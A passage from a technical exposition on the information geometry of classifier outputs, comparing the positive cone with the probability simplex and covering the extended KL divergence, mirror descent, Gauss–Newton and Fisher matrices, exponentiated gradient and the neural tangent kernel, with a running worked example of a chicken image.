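Any positive measure can be written as m = Mp, where the mass M is its total and the shape p is a probability vector. A small step then has dm_i = p_i dM + M dp_i. Squaring this and dividing by m_i = M p_i gives

p_i (dM)²/M + 2 dM dp_i + M (dp_i)²/p_i

Summing over the classes removes the middle term, because the dp_i sum to zero, and turns the first into (dM)²/M, because the p_i sum to one. The squared length of the step is therefore

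(dM)²/M + M Σ (dp_i)²/p_i

The second part is the Fisher metric on the simplex, multiplied by the mass. There is no cross term, so a change in mass is at right angles to every change in shape. In the square-root picture, mass and shape act as polar coordinates, where mass sets the distance from the origin and shape sets the direction.

The scores for the image of the chicken have a mass of 13.09. Moving 0.01 of the probability from chicken to cat has a squared length of 0.00063 on the simplex and 0.0082 on the cone at this mass. If the scores are read as expected counts, a change in proportions is easier to detect with 13 expected events than with one.

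Oda derives the split as an exact decomposition of Fisher information. In scattering experiments, one part comes from the overall scattering strength and the other from the distribution of outcomes. The same algebra holds for a classifier's scores, but whether their total mass is meaningful depends on the loss.

### A KL divergence for any total

The ordinary KL formula, Σ q_i log(q_i/m_i), does not work as a loss on the cone because a network could reduce it without limit by scaling up its outputs. For example, if q sums to one and m = 10q, every ratio q_i/m_i is 1/10 and the formula gives −log 10, or about −2.30, which is lower than its value of zero at m = q.

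The extended KL divergence adds two terms:

D⁺(q||m) = Σ (q_i log(q_i/m_i) − q_i + m_i)

The term m_i penalises mass. The derivative with respect to m_i is now 1 − q_i/m_i, which is zero only at m_i = q_i. The term −q_i is constant with respect to the prediction and sets the minimum to zero. For m = 10q the value is 6.70, and it is never negative for any m, because log x ≤ x − 1.

The new terms also allow the metric to be derived from the divergence without normalisation. The earlier derivation of the Fisher metric from the KL divergence used normalisation once, to remove the first-order term Σ dp_i. In the extended divergence, −q_i + m_i contributes −Σ dm_i for a step from m to m + dm, which cancels the corresponding first-order term. This leaves ½ Σ (dm_i)²/m_i, half the squared length in the cone metric. Lebanon carries out the same expansion for conditional models, weighting the terms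 for each input by how often the input occurs in the data.

The extended divergence separates into mass and shape, as Nielsen (2023) shows in *Divergences induced by dual subtractive and divisive normalizations of exponential families*. For a target with total one, the formula is

D⁺(q||m) = D(q||p) + (M − 1 − log M)

In the running example, logits of zero give a mass of 3. The shape part is 0.297, as before, the mass part is 3 − 1 − log 3 = 0.901, and the total is 1.198. The mass part is smallest at M = 1, whatever the shape. Training with this loss therefore pushes the network's scores towards a sum of one, which softmax guarantees by formula. If the target has a different total Q, the shape part is multiplied by Q and the loss is smallest when M = Q.

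### Merging classes and drawing straight lines

The main mathematical argument for the cone concerns two properties that a divergence may have.

Information monotonicity means that discarding detail never makes two measures look more different. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, chickens and dogs, and we merge cats and dogs into "not chicken". The merged labels carry less information, so a sensible divergence between two predictions should fall or stay the same. It should stay the same when both predictions divide "not chicken" between cats and dogs in the same proportions, because the lost detail could not have helped to distinguish the two predictions.

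Squared distance fails this test because merging classes can increase it. The squared distance between (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) is 0.06, and merging the first two classes, which gives (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), raises it to 0.08. The KL divergence of the first prediction from the second is 0.081 before and after. Amari proves that a divergence that sums one term per class is monotone on the simplex if and only if it is an f-divergence, which has the form Σ q_i f(m_i/q_i) with f convex. On the cone, f must also have its minimum value of zero at 1, so that inflating the scores cannot make the divergence negative. *The Space of Positive Transition Measures on a Markov Chain* (Nakajima, 2023) gives f(t) = −log t + t − 1 for the extended KL divergence.

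A dually flat space has two coordinate systems, each the gradient of a convex function of the other, and each with its own straight lines. Probabilities and log-odds are such a pair on the simplex. The Bregman divergence then obeys a version of Pythagoras's theorem. If a line from A to B is straight in one system, a line from B to C is straight in the other, and the two meet at a right angle, the divergence from A to C is the divergence from A to B plus the divergence from B to C. One can therefore find the best approximation within a model by dropping a perpendicular onto it.

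The split into mass and shape is an example. The path from the target q to the shape p stays on the simplex and is straight in the coordinates m_i. The path from p to m = Mp runs along a ray and is straight in the coordinates log m_i. The two paths meet at a right angle, and the divergences between their endpoints, 0.297 and 0.901, add up to 1.198.

"Flat" means something different here than it does for the cone metric. With the KL divergence, the simplex is dually flat, although its Fisher metric is that of a sphere.

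### The divergences that have both properties

On the simplex, the KL divergence and its reverse are the only divergences of this additive kind with both properties. Squared distance has the straight lines but fails the merging test, and most f-divergences pass that test but lack the straight lines. Amari asked what happens when the constraint is dropped, and proved that a whole family has both properties on the cone. In the form given by Nielsen (2025) in *Curved representational Bregman divergences and their applications*, the α-divergence is

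D_α(q||m) = 4/(1 − α²) · Σ ( (1−α)/2 · q_i + (1+α)/2 · m_i − q_i^((1−α)/2) · m_i^((1+α)/2) )

for any number α other than 1 and −1. Each term compares a weighted arithmetic mean of q_i and m_i with the corresponding geometric mean. As α approaches −1 the formula becomes the extended KL divergence, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the same divergence with its arguments exchanged. At α = 0 it is 2 Σ (√q_i − √m_i)², half the squared straight-line distance in the square-root picture. (Some papers number the family differently: in Nielsen's 2023 paper the two KL divergences are at 0 and 1.)

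Every α-divergence is an f-divergence, because each term is q_i times a function of m_i/q_i. To see that it is also a Bregman divergence, one changes coordinates. For α between −1 and 1, let

r_i = 2/(1−α) · m_i^((1−α)/2)

and take as the convex function the total mass Σ m_i, multiplied by 2/(1+α) and written in terms of the r_i. The total mass is linear in the m_i, so it produces no gap from its tangent plane there, but in the new coordinates it is curved. Working out the gap gives exactly D_α. At α = 0 the coordinates are 2√m_i and the convex function is half the ordinary squared length, ½ Σ r_i². In the limit α = 1 the coordinates become log m_i (after subtracting a constant) and the function becomes Σ exp(r_i).

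The choice of α determines which paths count as straight. Suppose the score for one class goes from 1 to 9. Halfway along the straight line in the r_i, the score is 5 for α = −1 (the arithmetic mean), 4 for α = 0 and 3 for α = 1 (the geometric mean). According to *Transport alpha divergences* (2025), the line for α = 0 is also the shortest path in the cone metric. For very small steps the choice of α makes no difference, since every α-divergence reduces to half the squared length in that metric.

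Normalisation spoils this because the equation Σ m_i = 1 describes a curved surface in most of these coordinates. At α = 0 it is the sphere Σ r_i² = 4, and a straight line between two points of a sphere leaves the sphere. The constraint is linear only for α = 1 and α = −1, where one of the two coordinate systems consists of the m_i themselves. *Logarithmic divergences from optimal transport and Rényi geometry* (2017) gives the curvature of the α-divergence geometry on the simplex as the constant (1 − α²)/4. This is zero at the two KL divergences and 1/4 at α = 0, which matches the curvature of a sphere of radius 2.

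Amari's theorem supports the claim that the cone is the simpler space, but it doesn't single out one divergence there. Infinitely many divergences on the cone have both properties, so a user who wants the extended KL divergence needs a further reason to choose it. On the simplex, the two properties together lead to the KL divergence, and hence to cross-entropy, with only the order of the arguments left to choose.

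Removing constraints does not always produce a dually flat space. Nakajima tried the same approach on Markov chains, which are processes that jump between states with fixed probabilities. At every point in the enlarged space, the convex function had one direction without curvature, so Nakajima had to impose a different linear constraint to make the space dually flat. Ordinary positive measures need no such constraint because the convex function also curves in the direction of total mass.

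### From logits to positive scores

A network's logits z can be read as a positive measure with m_i = exp(z_i). The softmax denominator, Σ exp(z_i), is the measure's total mass M, and its logarithm is the log-sum-exp function used in cross-entropy. In Nielsen's 2023 paper, these are two ways of normalising the same scores, since dividing exp(z_i) by M has the same effect as subtracting log M from z_i. Both are convex functions of the logits, but they lead to different geometries.

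| | log Σ exp(z_i) | Σ exp(z_i) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | probabilities p | scores m |
| Second derivative | diag(p) − ppᵀ | diag(m) |
| Bregman divergence | KL | extended KL |
| Squared length of adding ε to every logit | 0 | Mε² |
| Gradient of the divergence from the label, chicken image | (0.21, −0.31, 0.10) | (2.72, 8.03, 1.35) |

The second derivative in the right-hand column is the cone metric written in logits, because substituting dm_i = m_i dz_i turns Σ (dm_i)²/m_i into Σ exp(z_i)(dz_i)². This matrix is diagonal and, unlike the one for log-sum-exp, always has an inverse. Nielsen notes that log-sum-exp is convex but not strictly convex until one of the logits is fixed, for instance at zero. Without that constraint, log-sum-exp is linear in the direction that shifts all logits equally, whereas Σ exp(z_i) curves upwards in that direction.

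During training, softmax with cross-entropy raises the chicken's logit, whereas the extended KL divergence lowers it because the chicken's score, 9.03, is above the target of 1. The divergence also lowers the logits for cat and dog, and most of its gradient comes from the large mass.

The loss determines which column applies. In a softmax classifier, the cone metric gives the common shift a length with no statistical meaning, so the simplex view describes the prediction better. If the loss is the extended KL divergence, or if the outputs stand for expected counts, the mass is part of the prediction and the simplex metric does not measure it. This second group includes some established methods, such as AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Lebanon points out that AdaBoost minimises an extended KL divergence, as logistic regression does.

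Working on the cone helps less when a model's partition function Z is intractable. The extended KL divergence contains the mass M, which is the same sum over all outcomes as Z, and computing Z is as intractable as computing log Z. The one advantage is that Z enters the loss directly instead of through a logarithm. A suitably weighted average over randomly sampled outcomes is an unbiased estimate of Z, but the logarithm of that average is a biased estimate of log Z.

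### Growth without competition

Dropping the constraint also simplifies the replicator equation. On the simplex, the natural gradient of an objective with derivatives F_i is p_i(F_i − Σ_j p_j F_j), and the average appears because the entries of every step have to sum to zero. On the cone they do not, and the flow is

dm_i/dt = m_i F_i

The average has disappeared. Each class grows or shrinks at its own rate, and Mielke calls an equation of this form a growth equation.

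In biology, m_i is the number of organisms of type i. Suppose two types of bacteria are equally common and grow at rates of 3 and 1. Both populations increase, but the second type's share falls because it grows more slowly than the average rate of 2. In general, the total M grows at the rate Σ_j m_j F_j, which is M times the average of the F_j under p. Differentiating p_i = m_i/M then gives the replicator equation, dp_i/dt = p_i(F_i − Σ_j p_j F_j). The average is subtracted because the shares must sum to 1. Similarly, in Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior by its likelihood treats every hypothesis separately, and only the final division makes one hypothesis's probability fall when another's rises.

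Subtracting the average did have the advantage of making the flow independent of the objective's values off the simplex. On the cone, adding λ(Σ m_i − 1) to the objective raises every class's growth rate by λ. An objective for the cone must therefore be defined at every mass, and two losses that agree on all probability vectors can produce different training. For example, the mass grows without limit under the ordinary KL formula but settles at the target's total under the extended one.

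### Outputs with no positive reading

The cone metric divides by m_i, so it is valid only for positive outputs. Networks trained with squared error routinely produce outputs that are zero or negative. For example, a network that predicts temperature in degrees Celsius may correctly output −3, but the square-root map is undefined for negative numbers.

The squared error compares the output z itself with the measured temperature, so an error of 0.1 degrees adds the same loss at −3 as at 3. Exponentiating the output would give a positive number for every real z, but under the cone metric for exp(z), a step of 0.1 degrees has a squared length of 0.0005 at −3 and 0.2 at 3, about 400 times as much. Nothing about temperatures or the loss justifies this difference.

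## The view that the loss function supplies the geometry

For a network that predicts temperatures, squared error provides a suitable measure of distance, because the second derivative of ½(z − y)² with respect to the output z is 1 at every temperature. The loss-based view extends this to any smooth, strictly convex loss whose matrix of second derivatives, H, is invertible. The squared length of a small step dz in the outputs can then be defined as dzᵀH dz. The outputs do not have to be positive or have a fixed total. Softmax with cross-entropy is one case of this construction, and its H is the Fisher metric.

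The outputs alone do not determine a metric, because the same numbers can be read in different ways, and each reading has its own loss and so its own H. Ollivier's *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* lists several readings. The outputs can be the means of bell curves with variance 1, which leads to squared error, or logits for a softmax. The probability of a class can also be its squared output divided by the sum of all the squared outputs. For the chicken image's outputs (1.0, 2.2, 0.3), this third reading gives probabilities of (0.17, 0.82, 0.02), while softmax gives (0.21, 0.69, 0.10).

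Many common losses have the form

L(z) = A(z) − q·z

where q is the target and A is a convex function that does not involve the target. For cross-entropy, A is log-sum-exp. For squared error, it is ½Σ z_i², if we ignore a constant. The term q·z is linear in z, so it adds nothing to the second derivative, and H is the same for every target.

Other convex losses lack this property. For example, log cosh(z − y), a smooth substitute for absolute error, has a second derivative at z = 0 of 1 if the target y is 0, but only 0.0099 if y is 3. The length of the same step from the same output would depend on the label, so this H does not measure a distance between predictions. Two functions with equal second derivatives differ only by a linear function and a constant. A loss therefore gives the same H for every label only if it has the form A(z) − q·z, with q computed from the label, apart from terms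 that do not involve z.

### Mirror descent

An ordinary gradient step of size α on a function f moves from z_t to the point z that minimises

∇f(z_t)·z + (1/2α) Σ (z_i − z_{t,i})²

The first term favours going downhill, and the second penalises going far. Mirror descent, which Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed, replaces the squared distance with another measure of proximity. The usual choice is the Bregman divergence of a convex function A,

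B(z, z_t) = A(z) − A(z_t) − ∇A(z_t)·(z − z_t)

which is half the squared distance when A is ½Σ z_i². The step now minimises ∇f(z_t)·z + B(z, z_t)/α. Setting the derivative to zero gives

∇A(z_{t+1}) = ∇A(z_t) − α∇f(z_t)

The vector μ = ∇A(z) contains the dual coordinates of z. Mirror descent computes the gradient with respect to z, takes the step in μ, and converts the result back to z. If A is log-sum-exp, the dual coordinates are the softmax probabilities.

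Raskutti and Mukherjee (2013), in *The information geometry of mirror descent*, prove that this is natural gradient descent in the dual coordinates. A small step satisfies dμ = H dz, so the squared length dzᵀH dz equals dμᵀH⁻¹dμ, and the matrix of the metric in dual coordinates is H⁻¹. By the chain rule, ∇f with respect to z is H times ∇f with respect to μ. The mirror descent step is therefore

μ_{t+1} = μ_t − αH ∇_μ f

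and this is the natural gradient step, because H is the inverse of the metric's matrix. The two agree exactly for steps of any size. A program can thus follow this natural gradient without computing or inverting a matrix, provided that it can convert between z and μ.

The equivalence also means that mirror descent has the statistical accuracy that Amari proved for the natural gradient. Suppose a model has no inputs and only has to learn how common each class is. With log-sum-exp as A and a step size of 1/k for the k-th label, the update is p ← p + (y_k − p)/k. Grosse points out that such an update computes a running average. Here it gives the observed class frequencies, which are the maximum-likelihood estimate from the labels seen so far.

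For finite steps, the result depends on which coordinates are used to compute the slope and which are used to take the step. In the running example, mirror descent on the logits with step size 1 subtracts p − q from the probabilities and lands exactly on the target. If the program instead computes slopes in the probabilities and takes steps in their logarithms, it misses the target and lands where the earlier natural-gradient step on the logits did. *Dual Riemannian Newton Method on Statistical Manifolds* (2025) equates a natural-gradient step of size 1 with a generalised Newton step (Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature) when the second derivative of the objective equals the metric.

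Mirror descent and ordinary descent on transformed variables use the same transformation but take different steps. *Optimizing with constraints*, a tutorial, compares them on a quadratic function of two variables that must lie between 0 and 1. Each variable is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−u)) of an unconstrained number u. At the point (0.99, 0.40), the slopes in the two variables are −0.93 and −0.12. Ordinary descent on u multiplies these slopes by the derivatives of the sigmoid, 0.0099 and 0.24, which gives about −0.01 and −0.03, so the variable with the steeper slope moves more slowly. Mirror descent instead changes u in proportion to the original slopes.

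*Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2014) shows a weaker converse, that a natural-gradient step with any metric G is a mirror descent step if we take ½zᵀGz as the convex function, with G fixed at its current value, so the function changes at every step. A single function A works for every step only with some metrics. The metric dz_1² + (1 + z_1²)dz_2², for instance, is not the second derivative of any function, because the third derivatives would depend on the order of differentiation. A convex loss therefore supplies a special kind of metric, with dual coordinates.

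### The residual shrinks along a straight line

With the natural gradient, a prediction on the simplex follows the flow dp/dt = q − p. The same result holds for every loss of the form A(z) − q·z whose H has an inverse. The gradient of such a loss is the residual

r = ∇A(z) − q

For squared error and cross-entropy alike, this is the prediction minus the target. Let the outputs follow the natural gradient flow for the metric H,

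dz/dt = −H⁻¹r

The target is constant, so the residual changes at the rate

dr/dt = H dz/dt = −HH⁻¹r = −r

and the solution is r(t) = e^(−t) r(0). Every entry of the residual shrinks by the same factor, so ∇A(z) moves in a straight line towards q. It is halfway there at t = log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the function A. Mirror descent with a step of size α multiplies the residual by exactly 1 − α, so the result also has a version for finite steps.

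The proof does not use probability. For example, it applies to a single output z with A(z) = z²/2 + z⁴/4, which is not the log-partition function of any probability distribution, because a log-partition function cannot be a polynomial of degree above two. The residual is still z + z³ − q, and H is 1 + 3z². With q = 2 and a start at z = 0, the flow takes z + z³ from 0 to 1 by t = log 2, when z is 0.68. After that, z + z³ approaches 2 and z approaches 1.

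One condition is that ∇A can take the target value q. For A(z) = exp(z), the derivative is the positive score m = exp(z). If the score starts at 1 and the target is −1, the score follows the straight line m(t) = −1 + 2e^(−t). It reaches zero at t = log 2, and the flow stops there because z has gone to minus infinity. A target on the boundary, such as a one-hot label under softmax, causes less trouble because the flow keeps approaching it forever.

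Softmax also violates the condition that H has an inverse, but, as before, every solution of H dz/dt = −r gives the same path for the probabilities.

The theorem is general partly because of the choice of flow. Dividing the gradient by the curvature makes the gradient decay exponentially for any smooth, strictly convex function. For losses of the form A(z) − q·z, the metric is also the same for all targets, and ∇A(z), which often has a meaning of its own, follows a straight path. Under ordinary gradient flow on the outputs, dz/dt = −r, the residual instead obeys dr/dt = −Hr and generally follows a curve, because H shrinks some directions faster than others.

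### Five losses compared

The table applies the theorem to five losses. The last column shows the prediction for the chicken image once the residual has halved. The image starts from z = (1.0, 2.2, 0.3) and has the label (0, 1, 0).

| Loss | Output space | H | Flow | Chicken image at t = log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | logits, up to a common shift | diag(p) − ppᵀ | dp/dt = q − p | p = (0.10, 0.84, 0.05) |
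| Squared error | all real vectors | identity | dz/dt = q − z | z = (0.50, 1.60, 0.15) |
| Independent sigmoids, s_i = 1/(1 + e^(−z_i)) | all real vectors | diag(s_i(1 − s_i)) | ds/dt = q − s | s = (0.37, 0.95, 0.29) |
| Exponential potential, Σ exp(z_i) − q·z | all real vectors, with scores m_i = exp(z_i) | diag(m) | dm/dt = q − m | m = (1.36, 5.01, 0.67) |
| Hinge loss | all real vectors | zero almost everywhere | undefined | none |

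Independent sigmoids suit images that can show several animals at once. Each output gives the probability that a particular animal is present, so for three animals the probabilities can sum to anything between 0 and 3. The loss is the sum of three two-class cross-entropies. In this widely used setup, the outputs are probabilities but do not form a probability vector, and the straight-line result holds without adjusting for a common shift.

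The exponential potential gives the extended KL divergence, apart from a constant. Raskutti and Mukherjee list this potential as the function corresponding to Poisson counts.

Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which in its multi-class form is the larger of zero and 1 + (highest wrong output) − (correct output). It is zero when the correct output leads every other output by at least 1. The chicken's output leads by 1.2, so the loss and its gradient are both zero. If the image showed a cat, the loss would be 1 + 2.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, with gradient (−1, 1, 0). The loss consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks, so H is zero wherever it exists, every step has length zero, and H⁻¹ does not exist. Gradient descent still works on the hinge loss, but its measure of length has to come from something other than H.

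### The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix

A training program changes weights and affects outputs only through them. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small change dw in the weights moves the outputs by J dw, whose squared length is dwᵀJᵀHJ dw. Averaging over N training examples gives the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix,

G = (1/N) Σ JᵀHJ

Schraudolph introduced the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix in 2002, extending the Gauss–Newton matrix used in least-squares fitting to any convex loss. Grosse derives the same matrix by using the Bregman divergence of the loss to measure how far the outputs move. He calls a metric of this kind a pullback metric, because it takes a measure of distance between outputs and applies it to the weights.

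For a single weight, G varies widely with the loss. If the weight adds directly to the chicken's logit only, then J = (0, 1, 0) and G is the middle diagonal entry of H. On the chicken image, this is 0.21 for softmax cross-entropy, 1 for squared error and 9.03 for the exponential potential. For a weight that adds equally to all three logits, the corresponding values are 0, 3 and 13.09.

The matrix G also approximates the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. The exact second derivative has another term, which multiplies each output's curvature with respect to the weights by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, notes that this term vanishes when the network predicts every training example perfectly. Omitting it ensures that G has no directions of negative curvature, in which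 Newton's method can take huge, useless steps.

The Fisher matrix of a network has the same form, with the Fisher matrix of the predicted distribution in place of H. Suppose that the loss is a negative log-likelihood, −log r(y|z), where r(y|z) is the probability of label y given the outputs z. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix then uses the second derivative of this loss at the observed label. The Fisher matrix uses the average of the second derivative over labels drawn from the model's own prediction. The two agree if the second derivative does not depend on the label. Martens shows that this happens when

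log r(y|z) = z·T(y) − log Z(z)

for some function T of the label, where Z is the partition function. Distributions of this form make up an exponential family, and z contains its natural parameters. Only log Z(z) has a second derivative in z, and it does not involve y. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) and *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) prove the equality in the same way. It covers the first four losses in the table. They correspond to a categorical distribution, bell curves with fixed variance, independent yes-or-no outcomes and Poisson counts.

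The condition that the outputs are natural parameters is easy to violate by accident. A programmer can treat softmax as the last layer of the network, so that the outputs are probabilities and the loss is −Σ y_i log p_i, or as part of the loss, so that the outputs are logits. Both arrangements give the same predictions and gradient, but in the first, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the probabilities depends on the label. In terms of the logits, the inner matrix is then (y − p)(y − p)ᵀ, which has rank one. For the chicken image, its diagonal is (0.04, 0.10, 0.01), whereas the diagonal of the Fisher matrix is (0.16, 0.21, 0.09). Schraudolph recommended making softmax part of the loss, which gives the Fisher matrix.

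The rank-one matrix is the outer product of the logit gradient with itself. Averaging such products over the training examples, using gradients with respect to the weights instead of the logits, gives the "empirical Fisher", which many programs use in place of the true Fisher matrix because it is easier to compute. Martens shows the danger with the function ½θ². Its gradient is θ and the true Fisher matrix of the corresponding model is 1, so a natural-gradient step of size 1 lands on the minimum. The empirical Fisher is θ², which changes the step to −1/θ and moves θ from 0.1 to −9.9.

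When the Fisher and generalised Gauss–Newton matrices are equal, the natural gradient has a second justification, which is that a step of size 1 minimises a quadratic approximation to the loss. This approximation can fail for large steps, so practical methods also limit or penalise step size.

### Exponentiated gradient with and without normalisation

Normalisation is optional in a well-studied pair of algorithms for predicting one number at a time. In *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, Kivinen and Warmuth (1997) consider a learner that receives N inputs x, predicts ŷ = w·x, then sees the true value y and incurs a loss of (y − ŷ)². The positive vector here contains the predictor's weights, not scores for classes. After each trial, the learner chooses new weights that stay close to the old ones but would have predicted better.

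If the extended KL divergence measures closeness, the derivation of mirror descent gives

w_i ← w_i exp(−2η(ŷ − y)x_i)

where η is the learning rate. This is the unnormalised exponentiated gradient update. Requiring the weights to sum to one gives the normalised version, which applies the same factors and then divides by the total. *DeGroot-Friedkin Map in Opinion Dynamics is Mirror Descent* (2018) describes the general pattern: mirror descent under a constraint is natural gradient descent in the dual coordinates followed by a projection. Division by the total is the projection in this case.

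Suppose all three weights are 1/3, the inputs are (1, 0.5, 0), the true value is 1 and η is 0.5. The prediction is 0.5. The unnormalised update gives the weights (0.55, 0.43, 0.33), which would predict 0.76. The normalised update gives (0.42, 0.33, 0.25), which would predict 0.58. Normalisation lowered the third weight, although its input was zero and so the trial contained no evidence about it. A normalised learner can predict only weighted averages of its inputs, so with these inputs it could never predict 3.

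Kivinen and Warmuth prove bounds on the total loss that hold for any sequence of trials. They compare the learner with any fixed weight vector u, and the difference between the two total losses is the learner's regret. If the inputs on each trial span a range of at most R, the normalised algorithm with a suitable learning rate has a total loss of at most

(3/2) (Loss(u) + R² D(u||w_start))

for every probability vector u. From a uniform start, the KL divergence is at most log N. If the learner knows in advance that some u has a loss of at most K and a divergence of at most D from the start, it can choose a better learning rate, and its regret is then at most R√(2KD) + R²D/2.

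To compare this with ordinary gradient descent, they also allow negative weights by giving the learner a positive and a negative copy of each input. Suppose that 3 of 1,000 inputs matter, each with a weight of 1, that every input is 1 or −1, and that there is no noise. The bound on the total loss is 3,000 for gradient descent and about 137 for exponentiated gradient. If instead all 1,000 inputs matter equally and only one is active in each trial, the bound is 1,000 for gradient descent and about 15 million for exponentiated gradient. These are upper limits, but experiments on simple artificial data supported the same conclusions about which algorithm suits which problem.

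The advantage for sparse targets does not depend on normalisation. Amid and Warmuth (2020), in *Winnowing with Gradient Descent*, report that the normalised and unnormalised versions both have a total loss of order log N when a sparse weight vector fits the data without noise, and that noise adds square-root terms for both. This may be because the extended KL divergence from the starting weights to the target grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, even when the target weights do not sum to 1. If k target weights equal 1, the rest are zero and each weight starts at 1/N, the divergence is k log N − k + 1. The two versions may still perform differently, because bounds of the same order can have different constant factors.

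Kivinen and Warmuth prove their bounds only for squared error, and they warn that cross-entropy can make the normalised update unstable. If the learner predicts 0.01 and the true value is 0.5, the slope of the loss is about −49.5, and with η = 1 the update multiplies the relevant weight by e^49.5. The next prediction is almost 1, and later ones can swing back and forth. The finite natural-gradient step that added 69 to a logit fails for the same reason.

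### Is a geometry chosen through the loss arbitrary?

Gradient descent and both exponentiated gradient algorithms minimise the same squared error, but their geometries differ. Which one learns faster depends on whether the best weights are sparse, and the loss contains no information about that. So a loss has one associated geometry, but a trainer can combine the loss with a different geometry. Grosse similarly argues that, for classifiers, the Fisher metric should not automatically take precedence over ordinary distance between logits. In 2021 he knew of no direct comparison of the two.

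Critics can also object that no such geometry is canonical. Predicting the true class probabilities minimises both expected squared error and expected cross-entropy, but the two losses give different metrics and different paths. The metric also depends on which numbers count as the outputs. Martens gives the example of a network that predicts the mean and log-variance of a normal distribution. If both outputs are 0 and the observed value is 2, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss has rows (1, 2) and (2, 2). Its determinant is −2, so some steps would have a negative squared length. The Fisher matrix at the same point is diagonal with entries 1 and ½, so it is a valid metric. Choosing the natural parameters as outputs fixes the problem by making the loss convex, but the reason for choosing them comes from probability theory.

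Another objection is that the metric need not respect data processing, so discarding information can lengthen a step. Squared distance, for instance, can grow when two classes are merged. This counts against squared error when the outputs are class probabilities, but not when they are temperatures. If each output is the mean of a measurement with variance 1, the identity matrix is the Fisher metric, and discarding detail from the measurements cannot lengthen a step. Keeping only the average of two measurements, for example, changes the squared length from dz_1² + dz_2² to ½(dz_1 + dz_2)², which is never larger. A loss with no probabilistic interpretation, such as z²/2 + z⁴/4 − qz, has no such guarantee.

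Defenders of the loss-based view can reply that the loss is what the trainer has chosen to care about. If the harm from a forecaster's errors grows with their square, the forecaster has no reason to measure predictions by how easily data could distinguish them. This reply is good when the loss describes the real consequences of errors, but weaker for most classifiers, whose trainers often care about the number of mistakes. That number stays constant under almost every small change in the outputs, so its second derivative, like that of the hinge loss, is zero almost everywhere and supplies no metric. Cross-entropy is a smooth substitute, and people usually justify choosing it over other smooth substitutes by its meaning as a log-likelihood.

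## The objection that networks are trained in weight space

The three views so far treat a classifier's outputs as free to move, but ordinary training programs change only the weights. They also measure their steps in the weights. Plain gradient descent uses Euclidean length, and Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. A sceptic can accept every theorem about the simplex, the positive cone and convex losses and still deny that any of them describes training, whether or not the outputs sum to one.

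One classical argument for the natural gradient, Amari's proof of its long-run accuracy, is also weaker than it looks. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* shows that ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size converges just as fast in the long run if the program averages the weights over time. The natural gradient may still have an advantage early in training, because second-order methods can recover faster from a bad starting point.

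### From a step in the weights to a step in the logits

The sceptic's point has a precise form. Put the logits of all the training examples into one long vector z, and do the same with the probabilities p and the labels y. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the weights w, with one row per logit and one column per weight. If the loss is the sum of the cross-entropies, its gradient with respect to z is p − y, and the chain rule makes its gradient with respect to the weights Jᵀ(p − y). Gradient flow on the weights is therefore dw/dt = −Jᵀ(p − y). A small change dw moves the logits by J dw, so

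dz/dt = −K(p − y), with K = JJᵀ

Theorists call K the neural tangent kernel. Each entry is the dot product of two logits' gradients with respect to the weights, so it measures how much a gradient step that raises one logit also raises the other. If K were the identity matrix, the logits would follow the ordinary gradient flow described in the background section.

The textbook's linear classifier shows what K does. Let the chicken image have the pixels (1, 0, 1, 0), and add a cat image with the pixels (1, 1, 0, 0). Different classes use different weights, so the entries of K between classes are zero. Within a class, the entry is the dot product of the two images' pixels, plus 1 for the constant term. This gives 3 for an image with itself and 2 for one image with the other. With all weights at zero, both predictions are uniform, and y − p is (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) for the chicken image and (2/3,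 −1/3, −1/3) for the cat image. The logits of the chicken image then change at the rate

3 × (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) + 2 × (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) = (1/3, 4/3, −5/3)

The probability the network assigns to "cat" for the chicken image rises by 1/9 per unit of time. Both ordinary descent on the logits and the natural gradient on the simplex would have lowered it. It rises because the two images share a bright pixel and a constant term, and reducing the loss on the cat image raises the weights attached to them.

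The objection applies equally to normalised and unnormalised outputs, and other losses and optimisers change the formula only slightly. For squared error or positive scores, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs replaces p − y, and K is computed from those outputs in the same way. If the optimiser rescales each weight's gradient, as Adam does when we ignore its running average of gradients, K becomes JPJᵀ, where P is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors.

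Weight-space training still has an output geometry when K has an inverse. Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2024), in *Gradient flow in parameter space is equivalent to linear interpolation*, point out that the outputs then follow a path of steepest descent under the metric K⁻¹. But K depends on the weights and not only on the outputs, so two networks can make identical predictions on every training example, yet have different kernels and move in different directions. A theorem stated only in terms of the outputs can't account for this difference.

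### How the natural gradient removes K

The natural gradient for the weights uses the Fisher matrix G = JᵀHJ, where H now contains one block diag(p) − ppᵀ for each example. The step solves G dw/dt = −Jᵀ(p − y). Since J dw/dt is dz/dt, we can rewrite this as

Jᵀ(H dz/dt + p − y) = 0

Suppose that J has full row rank, which means that its rows are linearly independent and that some small change in the weights can produce any desired small change in all the training logits at once. Then Jᵀ sends only the zero vector to zero, so the bracket must vanish. And because H dz is the change in the softmax probabilities, we get

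dp/dt = y − p

separately for every training example. K has dropped out. On the chicken image, the probability of a cat now falls at a rate of 1/3, as it would if the cat image did not exist.

The same steps work for any loss of the form A(z) − q·z, so the straight-line theorem of the previous section also holds for the weights under the same rank condition, even when the outputs are not normalised.

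With softmax, the equation does not determine the shift common to all of an example's logits, as was the case for logits alone. The pseudo-inverse again gives the shortest solution, but length is now measured in the weights, and *On the Locality of the Natural Gradient for Deep Learning* points out that this length may be unrelated to the Fisher metric. In the running example, the logits still move by (1.1, −0.4, −0.7) if all three respond equally to their weights. If the first responds twice as strongly as the others, so that K has 4, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, they move by (1.47, −0.03, −0.33), but the probabilities change by the same amounts as before.

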